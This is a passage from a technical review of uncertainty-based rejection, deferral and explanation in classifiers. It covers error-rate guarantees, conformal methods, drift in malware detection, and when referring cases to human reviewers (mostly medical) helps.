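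Which score is best can also depend on how much reviewers can check. Maganti and Gowda studied medical image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. They compared a score based on class probabilities with one that measured how much the output changed when they flipped or rotated the image. In four of nine combinations of dataset and network, the score with the better AUROC caught fewer errors when reviewers could check 20% of the pixels.

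### Setting a threshold for a guaranteed error rate

A regulator or hospital may want to limit the selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases a model answers. The algorithm in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* takes a labelled sample, a maximum risk and an allowed chance of exceeding it. It runs a binary search over thresholds, computes an upper limit on the selective risk at each, and returns a threshold with its limit.

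The limit is easiest to calculate when there are no errors. Suppose a threshold chosen beforehand accepts 300 held-out cases and every answer is right. If the true selective risk were $r$, the chance of this result would be $(1-r)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$r=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

The 95% upper limit is therefore about 1%. One error among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 accepted cases without an error.

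Searching for the threshold on the same sample weakens the guarantee. With 1,000 labelled cases, the algorithm takes ten steps and divides the 5% chance of failure equally among them, so each step gets 0.5%. The upper limit on the error rate for 300 error-free cases then rises to about 1.75%.

The limit applies to the average error rate over all accepted cases. If only three of the 300 patients have a rare condition, three right answers give a 95% upper limit of 63% on the error rate for that group. The limit also assumes that the cases are independent. One of Maganti and Gowda's datasets, of retinal blood vessels, had only four images for fitting the deferral rule. Those images contain many pixels, but pixels from one image tend to share causes of error, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

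Conformal risk control is another way to guarantee an error rate. It limits the expected value of any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Selective risk does not qualify, since in the opening table it rose from 0.143 to 0.25 when the system answered fewer cases. The share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer does qualify. With $n$ held-out inputs, the designer chooses the most lenient threshold at which the number $k$ of wrong answers released satisfies

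$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted share. With 999 inputs and $\alpha=0.01$, up to nine wrong answers may get through. If the system answers only half of all inputs, however, 1% of inputs is 2% of answers. The guarantee also holds on average over possible held-out samples, so any particular sample can give a threshold that is too lenient.

### Separate data for weights, calibration and threshold

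A designer who picks the weights, the calibration curve and the threshold on the same cases will get results on those cases that look too good. A system with a true selective risk of 1% has a 4.9% chance of answering 300 held-out cases without an error. If a designer tries 20 sets of weights, each with that true risk, and the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one set has a perfect record. The calculation above would then put the limit on that set's risk at 1%, without allowing for the search. Results on the same cases are not fully independent, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

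Using separate data for each choice would prevent this but leave few errors in each part. If a classifier makes 50 errors on 5,000 held-out examples, splitting the examples three ways leaves about 17 errors in each part, even before any are set aside for a final test. Few systems need every step, though. Fixed weights need no labelled data, a threshold set by cost follows from the calibration curve, and a threshold set by budget doesn't need the curve.

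Cross-validation can make fuller use of the data. The designer divides the examples into, say, ten parts, trains a network on nine and scores the tenth, then repeats this for each part so that every example has a score from a network that did not train on it.

The parts must also not share near-duplicate images or patients. An early version of Sharma's system reached 98.9% accuracy with a random split, but nearly half the images had a near-duplicate in the collection, so the network had in effect already seen some test images. Accuracy was about 96% when all near-duplicates of an image were kept in the same part. The collection has no patient identifiers, so different scans of one patient could still be in different parts. Sharma warns that this could make the calibration and the 5% deferral rule look better than they would be on new patients.

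### Why fitted distances are too small

Prototype distance needs particular care, because examples lie closer to a mean computed from them than new examples do. The fitted covariance also stretches along whatever directions those examples happen to vary in, which shortens their Mahalanobis distances further. For $n$ examples with $d$ features, the average squared distance to their own fitted mean is always $d(n-1)/n$. For new examples from the same Gaussian distribution, it is larger by a factor of

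$$\frac{n+1}{n-d-2}.$$

With 100 features, the factor is 1.11 for 1,000 examples and 2.05 for 200. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the fitted distances therefore rejects more than 1% of new inputs, and many more when there are few examples per feature.

The formula accounts for most of the gap in distance between fitted and new coughs that made the threshold in *SECURE-AI* fail. The fitted coughs' average distance of 30.8 implies roughly 950 features, since $30.8^2$ is 949. The test half of the data contained 1,899 correctly detected coughs, and the fitted half presumably had about as many. With these values, the formula gives a ratio of about 2.0 between the squared distances of new and fitted coughs, and the observed ratio was about 2.3.

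Distances are even smaller for examples the network was trained on, because training moves examples of the same class closer together. Computing the reference distances on examples that were not used to train the network or compute the prototypes corrects both problems.

### Thresholds set on unseen patients

Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez (2026), in *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes*, set their thresholds on held-out patients. Their system reads the notes of patients at a Madrid hospital and predicts whether a doctor suspected HIV. It answers only if the case passes two checks:

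- **Conformal prediction.** After temperature scaling, the system compares the case with held-out patients of each class. It keeps a class as possible unless the case would be among the least typical share $\alpha$ of those patients. If both classes remain possible, or neither does, a doctor decides.
- **Distance.** The system measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of several prototypes for the predicted class. It defers the case if the distance exceeds the 99th percentile among correctly classified held-out patients of that class.

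Both checks use separate reference values for the two classes, which guards against the miscalibration by class described above. The table shows the results for 1,373 test patients with $\alpha=0.05$. F2 is like F1 but penalises missed suspicions more than false alarms.

| Rule for answering | Patients answered | F2 among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on predictive uncertainty | 99.3% | 0.824 |
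| Distance check only | 98.8% | 0.831 |
| Conformal check only | 92.6% | 0.902 |
| Both checks | 91.3% | 0.913 |

The distance threshold held up well on new data. It was meant to defer about 1% of correctly classified patients, and it deferred 1.2% of all test patients. The predictive uncertainty threshold was set at the 90th percentile, so it deferred 10% of the cases used to set it, but only 0.7% of the test patients.

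Morales-Sánchez and colleagues consider both checks essential, but the evidence for the distance check is weak. Adding it to the conformal check raised F2 by 0.011, and the 95% intervals (0.875 to 0.926 and 0.888 to 0.935) overlap heavily. According to the main text, the search that supported the choice of the 99th percentile used validation data, but according to the appendix it used the test set. If the appendix is right, the results may be slightly optimistic.

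The conformal guarantee limits the error rate across all patients, including those who receive no answer. When both classes remain possible, the true class is always one of them, so errors occur only in the other cases. With $\alpha=0.05$ and 91.3% of patients answered, up to about 5.5% of the answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. With a stricter $\alpha$ of 0.01, an ensemble version answered only 67.7% of patients, and the share of suspected cases that it passed to a doctor rose from 10.2% to 33.2%.

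All the patients came from one hospital. Morales-Sánchez and colleagues expect other hospitals to need new thresholds, because doctors differ in how they write notes and in when they order an HIV test. They also warn that fixed distance thresholds are vulnerable to changes over time.

### Changes in class proportions

A calibrated probability can become wrong when a class becomes rarer, even if every case looks the same as before. Suppose a test result means a 30% chance of disease in a clinic where 10% of patients are ill. In a screening programme where 1% are ill, the odds of disease before the test are 11 times lower, so the odds after it are too. The same result then means a chance of about 4%.

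If only the class proportions change and the designer knows the new ones, this calculation can correct the class probabilities. A combined score has no such simple correction, because changing the probabilities alters the entropy in a complicated way and leaves the distance unchanged. The designer has to refit the calibration curve or reweight the held-out cases to match the new proportions.

### Drift in Android malware

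Malware changes constantly because its makers try to evade detection. *Aurora* tested how this affects rejection thresholds. For each month, it used the uncertainty scores from earlier months to set a threshold meant to reject a chosen number of apps, then counted the actual rejections. With a target of 400, one version of the classifier CADE rejected more than 1,500 apps in one month.

CADE lets us compare softmax with the distance to the nearest class mean. The table shows the version that engineers retrain from scratch every month with 50 newly labelled apps. The deviation is the average difference between the actual number of rejections and the target, as a percentage of the target. Both the deviation and the F1 score after rejection are averaged over targets from 100 to 1,500 apps.

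| Dataset | F1 without rejection | F1, rejecting by distance | F1, rejecting by softmax | Deviation, distance | Deviation, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 62% | 74% | 73% | 63% | 87% |
| APIGraph | 86% | 64% | 88% | 54% | 71% |
| Transcendent | 71% | 69% | 73% | 74% | 120% |

The distance thresholds came closer to their targets than the softmax thresholds on all three datasets, but both missed by more than half. When the engineers updated CADE each month instead of retraining it from scratch, the softmax thresholds were closer on all three. The comparison is uneven because softmax had a threshold for each class, while distance had only one.

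A steadier number of rejections did not mean better rejections. On APIGraph, rejecting apps by distance lowered F1 from 86% to 64%. *Aurora* acknowledges that a rise in rejections can be appropriate, since some months may contain more apps that deserve a second look. An operator who watches only the number of rejections will notice a change but cannot tell whether the rejections are still useful.

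Answering that question requires new labels. Maganti and Gowda trained deferral rules on one image dataset and applied them to another. The transferred rules were significantly worse than rules refitted on the new dataset in nine of 18 comparisons and better in four. Compared with using the raw uncertainty on the new dataset, they were better in eight and worse in seven, so transferring a learned rule had little advantage over using no learned rule. An operator can check a threshold by labelling a random sample of the answers that the system releases, then using the 300-case calculation to get a current limit on the error rate of released answers.

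### Manufactured uncertainty

All these methods assume that the operator wants an honest score. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) show in *Confidential Guardian* that an operator can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged, then use the uncertainty as an excuse to refuse service. A lender could make its model unsure about a group of applicants it does not want, then send them into a long review instead of openly rejecting them. An audit that checks only accuracy would miss this.

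A calibration check can expose the manipulation, because the model is right about the group far more often than its confidence implies. In a test on loan data, the targeted group made up about 2% of cases. The overall ECE rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, which an auditor could easily overlook, but the calibration error in the affected confidence bin was 0.114. Rabanser and colleagues therefore check every bin separately. They use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the result to an auditor without revealing the model.

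The check works only if the auditor's reference data include enough people from the affected group. Detection became less reliable as the researchers removed that group's cases from the data. Models can also be miscalibrated by accident, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a bad result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of intent.

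## Should a high score lead to an explanation, a human review or a refusal?

When a score passes its threshold, a system can explain its prediction, send the case to a person or refuse to answer. Designers disagree most about explanations. Some want them for uncertain cases, because a person has to judge those. Others reply that when the model is uncertain, small changes in the input can have the most effect on how it reaches its answer. An explanation describes that process, so it may be as unreliable as the prediction.

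Most of this debate concerns feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its influence on the prediction. SHAP computes this number by adding the features in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes to the output. LIME alters the input thousands of times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.

### Are explanations less reliable when the model is uncertain?

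Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested this on four tabular datasets on wines, dry beans, rice grains and bacterial proteins. They trained logistic regression, a random forest, a small neural network and two gradient-boosting systems, then explained the predictions with SHAP, LIME and two gradient-based methods.

The researchers measured uncertainty as the variance of the predicted probability across several versions of a model. These versions were 50 dropout passes for the neural network and the 100 trees for the random forest. The gradient-boosting systems don't produce this variance, so the researchers used a separate random forest as a stand-in.

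In the first test, they corrupted the inputs by increasing amounts and compared the feature rankings before and after. In almost every setting, average uncertainty rose as the rankings became less stable, although the link was weaker for the bacterial proteins and when they corrupted the inputs by shuffling features between cases. On photographs of tomato leaves, the rank correlation between the averages at seven noise levels was −1.0, which shows only that uncertainty rose and stability fell at every step. Any two quantities that respond steadily to noise would give the same result.

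The second test compared individual inputs, as a gate would have to. The researchers divided the wine, bean and rice inputs into thirds by the random forest's variance, drew 50 from each third and added slight noise to them. SHAP rankings were much less stable in the most uncertain third than in the other two, on every dataset and at every noise level.

Mikriukov and colleagues did not compare the variance with entropy or the top probability, so either might predict unstable explanations just as well. If each tree puts all its probability on one class and a share $\bar p$ of the trees choose a given class, the variance is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which depends only on the averaged probability.

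A stable explanation can still be wrong. To test whether the top-ranked features drive the prediction, the researchers replaced up to five of them with typical values and measured the squared change in the log-odds. The change was much larger for inputs with low uncertainty, so they concluded that explanations of uncertain predictions are less faithful to the model.

A larger change does not show that an explanation is better, because confident predictions start further from even odds. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of 4.6, and one of 0.55 to log-odds of 0.2. If replacing the features brings both predictions to even odds, the squared changes are 21 and 0.04, even if both explanations named exactly the right features. A fairer test would also replace randomly chosen features of the same input and compare the two changes.

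In a further test, they added columns of random numbers to the data and retrained the models. SHAP gave these columns a larger share of the total attribution on uncertain inputs. But if the retrained model does rely on them there, the explanation is a faithful account of a bad prediction, and a reviewer who saw it would have a good reason to reject the answer. This supports showing explanations on uncertain cases.

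### Spend more on uncertain cases, or postpone them?

Mikriukov and colleagues propose two policies. Under the first, every case gets an explanation, but uncertain cases get a slower, more thorough method. The second postpones explanations for uncertain cases to save computation.

They did not test the first policy, and one of their results counts against it. For random forests they used TreeSHAP, which computes SHAP values exactly, and the explanations of uncertain predictions were still unstable. More computation can remove the sampling error from an approximate method such as LIME, but it cannot make an exact explanation stable when the model itself is unstable.

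For the second policy, let $m$ be the number of model runs needed to estimate uncertainty, $d$ the number needed for an explanation and $\nu$ the share of cases postponed. The cost relative to explaining everything is

$$q=\frac{m}{d}+(1-\nu).$$

With 50 dropout passes, 5,000 runs for LIME and half the cases postponed, $q$ is 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51.

To measure the benefit, they counted an explanation as stable if its feature ranking had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the ranking for the clean input. The table shows the share of stable explanations for the random forest. The figures for all cases and for postponed cases follow from the precision and recall they report.

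| Dataset | All cases | Explained, if half are postponed | Postponed, if half are | Postponed, if 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 65% | 74% | 55% | 62% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 63% | 11% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 75% | 33% |

Postponing half the rice cases left only stable explanations, but three quarters of the postponed explanations would have been stable too. Postponing the most uncertain 10% worked well for beans, where only about one in nine of the postponed explanations was stable. For wine, it was hardly better than postponing cases at random. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to noise in the wine labels, which are subjective quality ratings. The uncertainty also varied less between wines, relative to its average, than between beans or rice grains. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend choosing a separate threshold for each dataset.

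The results may be better than an operator would see in practice. The test pooled ten levels of added noise, so the gate could score well partly by detecting the noise level. The results for dropout variance were also weaker. With the neural network and LIME, postponing half the cases raised the average rank correlation from 0.635 to 0.692 for beans and from 0.751 to 0.811 for rice, but lowered it from 0.747 to 0.725 for wine.

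More seriously, the policy postpones only the explanation. If the system still shows its prediction, users get an unexplained answer in the cases where it is most likely to be wrong. A designer who considers a case too uncertain to explain should also consider withholding the prediction, or at least tell the user why the explanation is missing.

### Choosing the explanation by the type of uncertainty

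Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, give that reason to the user and vary the explanation as well. Their rule has three steps:

1. If epistemic uncertainty is high, withhold the usual explanation and tell the user that the model lacks relevant training.
2. Otherwise, if aleatoric uncertainty is high, give a counterfactual, which shows a change to the input that would lead to a different prediction. They use the nearest training example from another class.
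3. If both are low, give a feature attribution.

The idea behind the second step is that attributions are unstable near a class boundary, while a counterfactual there requires only a small change to the input. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that a slightly higher income would have led to approval. Under this rule, A (clear) gets a feature attribution and B (ambiguous) gets a counterfactual. C (unstable) and D (unfamiliar) get only the message about missing training.

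Zhu and colleagues tested the rule's assumptions on ten small tabular datasets. One of their measures of aleatoric uncertainty uses the classes of an input's nearest neighbours. Its rank correlation with the distance to the counterfactual ranged from −0.45 to −0.89, so ambiguous inputs did have closer counterfactuals. But much of this correlation follows from how the measure is defined, because it is high when the neighbours belong to different classes, and one of those neighbours is then usually a nearby counterfactual.

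Expected entropy from a random forest is closer to the entropy signal. For this measure, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to 0.30 and had the wrong sign on two datasets. The evidence for the assumption about attributions was stronger with this measure. SHAP values were less stable at higher expected entropy on all ten datasets, although the correlations were mostly modest (0.14 to 0.56).

The evidence for withholding explanations is weaker. It consists mainly of two extreme examples, the most uncertain sample in a dataset of glass types and the most uncertain image in a set of handwritten digits. The counterfactual for the digit was meaningless, but a rule for ordinary use needs evidence from cases near the threshold. Zhu and colleagues also did not test whether people understand counterfactuals better than attributions on ambiguous cases, although that supposed benefit is the main reason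 to switch between them.

### Explaining the uncertainty instead of the prediction

A system can also explain why it is uncertain. This avoids giving reasons for an answer that may be wrong, and it gives a reviewer somewhere to start. If the score is a weighted sum, each signal's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its percentile rank and 0.5, the rank of a typical case on every signal. With equal weights, the contributions are as follows.

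| Input | Composite score | Entropy | Dropout variance | Prototype distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, ambiguous | 0.48 | +0.15 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| C, unstable | 0.81 | +0.15 | +0.16 | 0 |
| D, unfamiliar | 0.43 | −0.10 | −0.13 | +0.16 |

B and D have similar totals, but the contributions show that B is ambiguous and D is far from the prototypes. But the row for C could lead a reviewer to mistake one problem for two, because predictive entropy already includes the disagreement between dropout passes.

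Each signal's contribution to the score shows which signal is high, but not why. SHAP can attribute the entropy to features of the input, but it can miss a conflict between them. Suppose a patient's age raises the log-odds of a disease by 2 and a blood test lowers them by 2, from a baseline of 0. With both features or neither, the probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. With only one, the entropy is 0.37. Adding age first therefore lowers the entropy by 0.33, and adding it after the blood test raises it by 0.33. SHAP averages these two effects, so it would attribute none of the uncertainty to age, or to the blood test by the same calculation, even though the conflict between them is the whole cause. Mikriukov and colleagues cite a method by Bley and colleagues that explains uncertainty through second-order effects, which can reflect pairs of features like these.

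Houston and Cosma (2023), in *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty*, measure conflict between features directly. This is one of seven measures in their composite score. Others include how mixed the classes are among similar cases, how unusual the case is and how close it lies to the boundary between classes. Houston and Cosma chose these measures because the same difficulties affect human decisions.

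One method combines seven measures by sorting past cases into overlapping clusters and recording the classifier's error rate in each. The score for a new case is the average of these error rates, weighted by how strongly the case belongs to each cluster. SHAP then divides the score among the measures. In one example, the system was fairly certain about a patient because most similar patients had the same outcome, although some of the patient's features pointed the other way.

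Houston and Cosma tested the score on 4,559 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They report that it detected errors better than the classifier's own confidence for nine of ten classifiers. The AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.79 for logistic regression, but only from 0.74 to 0.75 for the neural network used in the published explanations, so the main benefit for that network would have to come from the explanation. They leave the effect of such explanations on users' trust to future research.

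Explanations in plain language can also suggest a relationship that the data contradict. Across the public medical datasets that Houston and Cosma used for development, logistic regression made more errors on unusual cases, as a doctor would expect, but the neural network and two other classifiers made fewer. A designer should therefore check whether higher values of each measure go with more or fewer errors for the classifier in use before putting that measure into words.

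### Showing the nearest prototypes

Prototypes offer a more concrete explanation. The network that Vadillo and colleagues designed can turn its sampled prototypes back into images. It shows the closest ones from the predicted class as evidence for the answer and the closest ones from other classes as evidence against it. If a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9, the user sees similar examples of both and can understand why the network is uncertain.

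Showing the nearest prototype suits B better than D. An input far from every prototype still has a nearest one, and showing it could make a baseless prediction look justified. The system has to show the distance with the image or withhold the answer. Vadillo and colleagues tested withholding by discarding any input farther from its prototypes than 99% of the training examples predicted as the same class. They then measured how often an earlier network with fixed prototypes misclassified the discarded and the retained images.

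| Images | Share discarded | Error rate, discarded | Error rate, retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.0% | 23.7% | 0.5% |
| Clothing | 9.2% | 40.0% | 6.8% |
| Japanese characters | 11.2% | 51.0% | 4.4% |

The discarded images were clearly harder, and for more than one network, since the errors come from a different network. Based on the figures, the rule caught about 59% of the errors on digits and on Japanese characters, but only 37% on clothing. Most of the discarded digits and clothing images were classified correctly, so refusing them all would be wasteful if a person could check them. The threshold also discarded three to eleven times the intended 1% of images, again because distances are larger on new data.

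A prototype is a good explanation only if the network relies on the similarity being shown. *GRAPE*, the prototype system for chest X-rays, highlights the part of an image that most resembles its prototypes for a disease. On tuberculosis X-rays, the best-matching point fell inside the expert-marked area in only 8% of cases, averaged over five training runs, compared with about 6% for a random point. The paper warns that plausible prototype explanations may not reflect how the model decides, and that doctors could anchor on misleading pictures.

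### Warning the reviewer

*GRAPE* also uses prototypes to check a doctor's corrections. The doctor can correct the system by drawing a box on the X-ray and naming the finding inside it. If the prototypes for another finding match that area better by a set margin, the system warns the doctor before it applies the correction.

To test the warning, the researchers mislabeled a random half of 207 correct pairs of X-ray and finding. They then compared the rule with two signals from 30 dropout passes, at thresholds that gave similar false-alarm rates.

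| Warning signal | Wrong corrections caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype mismatch | 90.5% | 21.7% |
| Dropout variance of the similarity scores | 51.0% | 25.1% |
| Predictive entropy | 23.4% | 22.7% |

Entropy flagged wrong and right corrections about equally often, so it was no better than chance. This is unsurprising because the entropy of the whole image stays the same whatever name the doctor gives to one area. The prototype rule, by contrast, compares that name with the evidence inside the box. The result shows that a warning needs a signal that responds to the specific error, but it does not rank the three signals in general.

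The 90.5% also came from a test in which half the boxes were mislabelled. If doctors mislabelled 5% of boxes, only about 18% of the warnings would be right, and doctors might learn to ignore them. With stricter settings and a different trained version of the model, the rule caught 44.5% of the wrong corrections, with 3.4% false alarms. On a second set of X-rays with 14 findings, it caught 92.1% but also questioned 73.1% of the correct boxes. All the errors were simulated by swapping names, and real mistakes, such as a box around half a lesion, could be harder to detect.

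### When does human review help?

Sending a case to a person reduces errors only if that person is less likely than the model to be wrong about that case, so comparing their overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose a model and a doctor judge the same 100 scans, grouped by the model's uncertainty.

| Model's uncertainty | Scans | Model's errors | Doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 9 | 6 |
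| Medium | 30 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Low | 50 | 2 | 5 |

The model alone would make 15.5 errors and the doctor alone 14.6. If the doctor takes the 20 most uncertain scans, the total falls to 12.5, and if the doctor also takes the medium group, it falls to 11.6. Adding the medium group requires 30 more reviews to prevent 0.9 errors, which may not be worth the time. Having the doctor take the easy scans as well would increase the total, because the doctor makes more errors on them than the model does.

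Konuk, Welch and colleagues found this pattern in real data in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. Their models classified ovarian tumours in ultrasound images from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. Sixty-six doctors had also assessed the images, about 14 per examination, so the researchers could calculate what would have happened if the model had referred any given share of cases. The correct diagnoses came from tissue analysis.

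Doctors also made more errors on cases where the model's uncertainty was high, but fewer than the model did. At the best referral rate, every combination of model and doctors did better than either alone. On images from types of ultrasound machine that were not in the training data, the joint systems' F1 scores were about 4% higher than those of the model or the doctors alone, and doctors assessed only a quarter of the cases. Past a certain point, referring more cases made the results worse.

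The best uncertainty score for detecting errors was not always the best for deciding which cases to refer. On data from familiar hospitals, dropout detected the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.727 for an ordinary network. But the joint system's F1 score, averaged over referral rates from 0 to 50%, was 0.786 with dropout and 0.788 without it. This may partly be because dropout made the classifier itself less accurate. A score can also rank the model's errors well but refer cases that doctors get wrong too. An ideal referral score would estimate the difference between the model's and the reviewer's error rates, but entropy, dropout variance and prototype distance contain no information about the reviewer.

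These results show what referral could achieve with well-chosen settings, because Konuk and colleagues picked the best uncertainty measure for each model, and the best referral rate, from the same results they report. They warn that a threshold chosen on validation data may not work on images from new hospitals or machines, where the system needed more help from doctors. They used past assessments, so the study does not show how doctors behave when they know a model was unsure.

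Houston and Cosma cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people followed a model's advice more readily when the displayed probability was higher. Showing reviewers a low confidence might therefore encourage them to rely on their own judgment. Houston and Cosma also cite studies in which explanations of correct predictions did not overcome the biases of users who were wrong, so an explanation alone may not improve a review. A direct test would compare reviewers' errors on similar flagged cases when they receive no explanation, an explanation of the prediction or an explanation of the uncertainty.

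### Matching the response to the signals

The choice between answering, review and refusal is an extension of Chow's rule. Let $e_m$ be the model's chance of error on a case, $e_h$ the reviewer's chance of error, $r$ the cost of a review and $c$ the cost of leaving the case without an answer, with an error costing 1. The system should choose the smallest of

$$e_m\ \text{(answer)},\qquad e_h+r\ \text{(review)},\qquad c\ \text{(refuse)}.$$

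The best response depends on the reviewer's accuracy as well as on the signals. Suppose $r$ is 0.05 and $c$ is 0.3, and take the error rates of 4.5%, 54% and 41% that the earlier regression gave for A, B and D. The system answers A because the expected loss from answering, 0.045, is less than $r$ alone. If B is nearly as ambiguous to a person as to the model, and the reviewer errs 45% of the time, review has an expected loss of 0.50 and refusal is better. If a person can easily recognise D and errs only 10% of the time, review has an expected loss of 0.15 and is the best choice. If D were instead a corrupted image that nobody could read, refusal would be best.

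The table lists a reasonable default for each pattern, along with what the studies in this section and Mukhoti and colleagues' earlier digit experiment tested.

| Signals | Response | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| All low (A) | Answer, with a feature attribution if the user wants one | Partly: Mikriukov and colleagues found attributions more stable at low variance, but did not test them on users |
| Only entropy high (B) | Show a counterfactual or the nearest prototypes of the competing classes; refer the case if reviewers do better than the model, and otherwise refuse or seek another measurement | Referral: yes, on past assessments (Konuk and colleagues). Counterfactuals: only their distance (Zhu and colleagues). Prototypes: only through examples (Vadillo and colleagues) |
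| Dropout variance high, distance low (C) | Postpone the attribution, say that the prediction is unstable and refer the case | Postponing: yes, with gains on two datasets and a loss on one (Mikriukov and colleagues). Referral by dropout variance: no |
| Distance high (D) | Say that the input is unfamiliar and withhold the answer; refer the case if a person can recognise it, and label it for training | Withholding: yes, on small images (Vadillo and colleagues). Labelling: yes, with density in place of distance, on digits (Mukhoti and colleagues). Referral by distance: no |
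| Distance and another signal high | Treat the input as unfamiliar first | Not as a way of choosing a response |
| Reviewer's correction conflicts with the prototypes | Ask the reviewer to check it | Yes, with simulated mistakes (*GRAPE*) |
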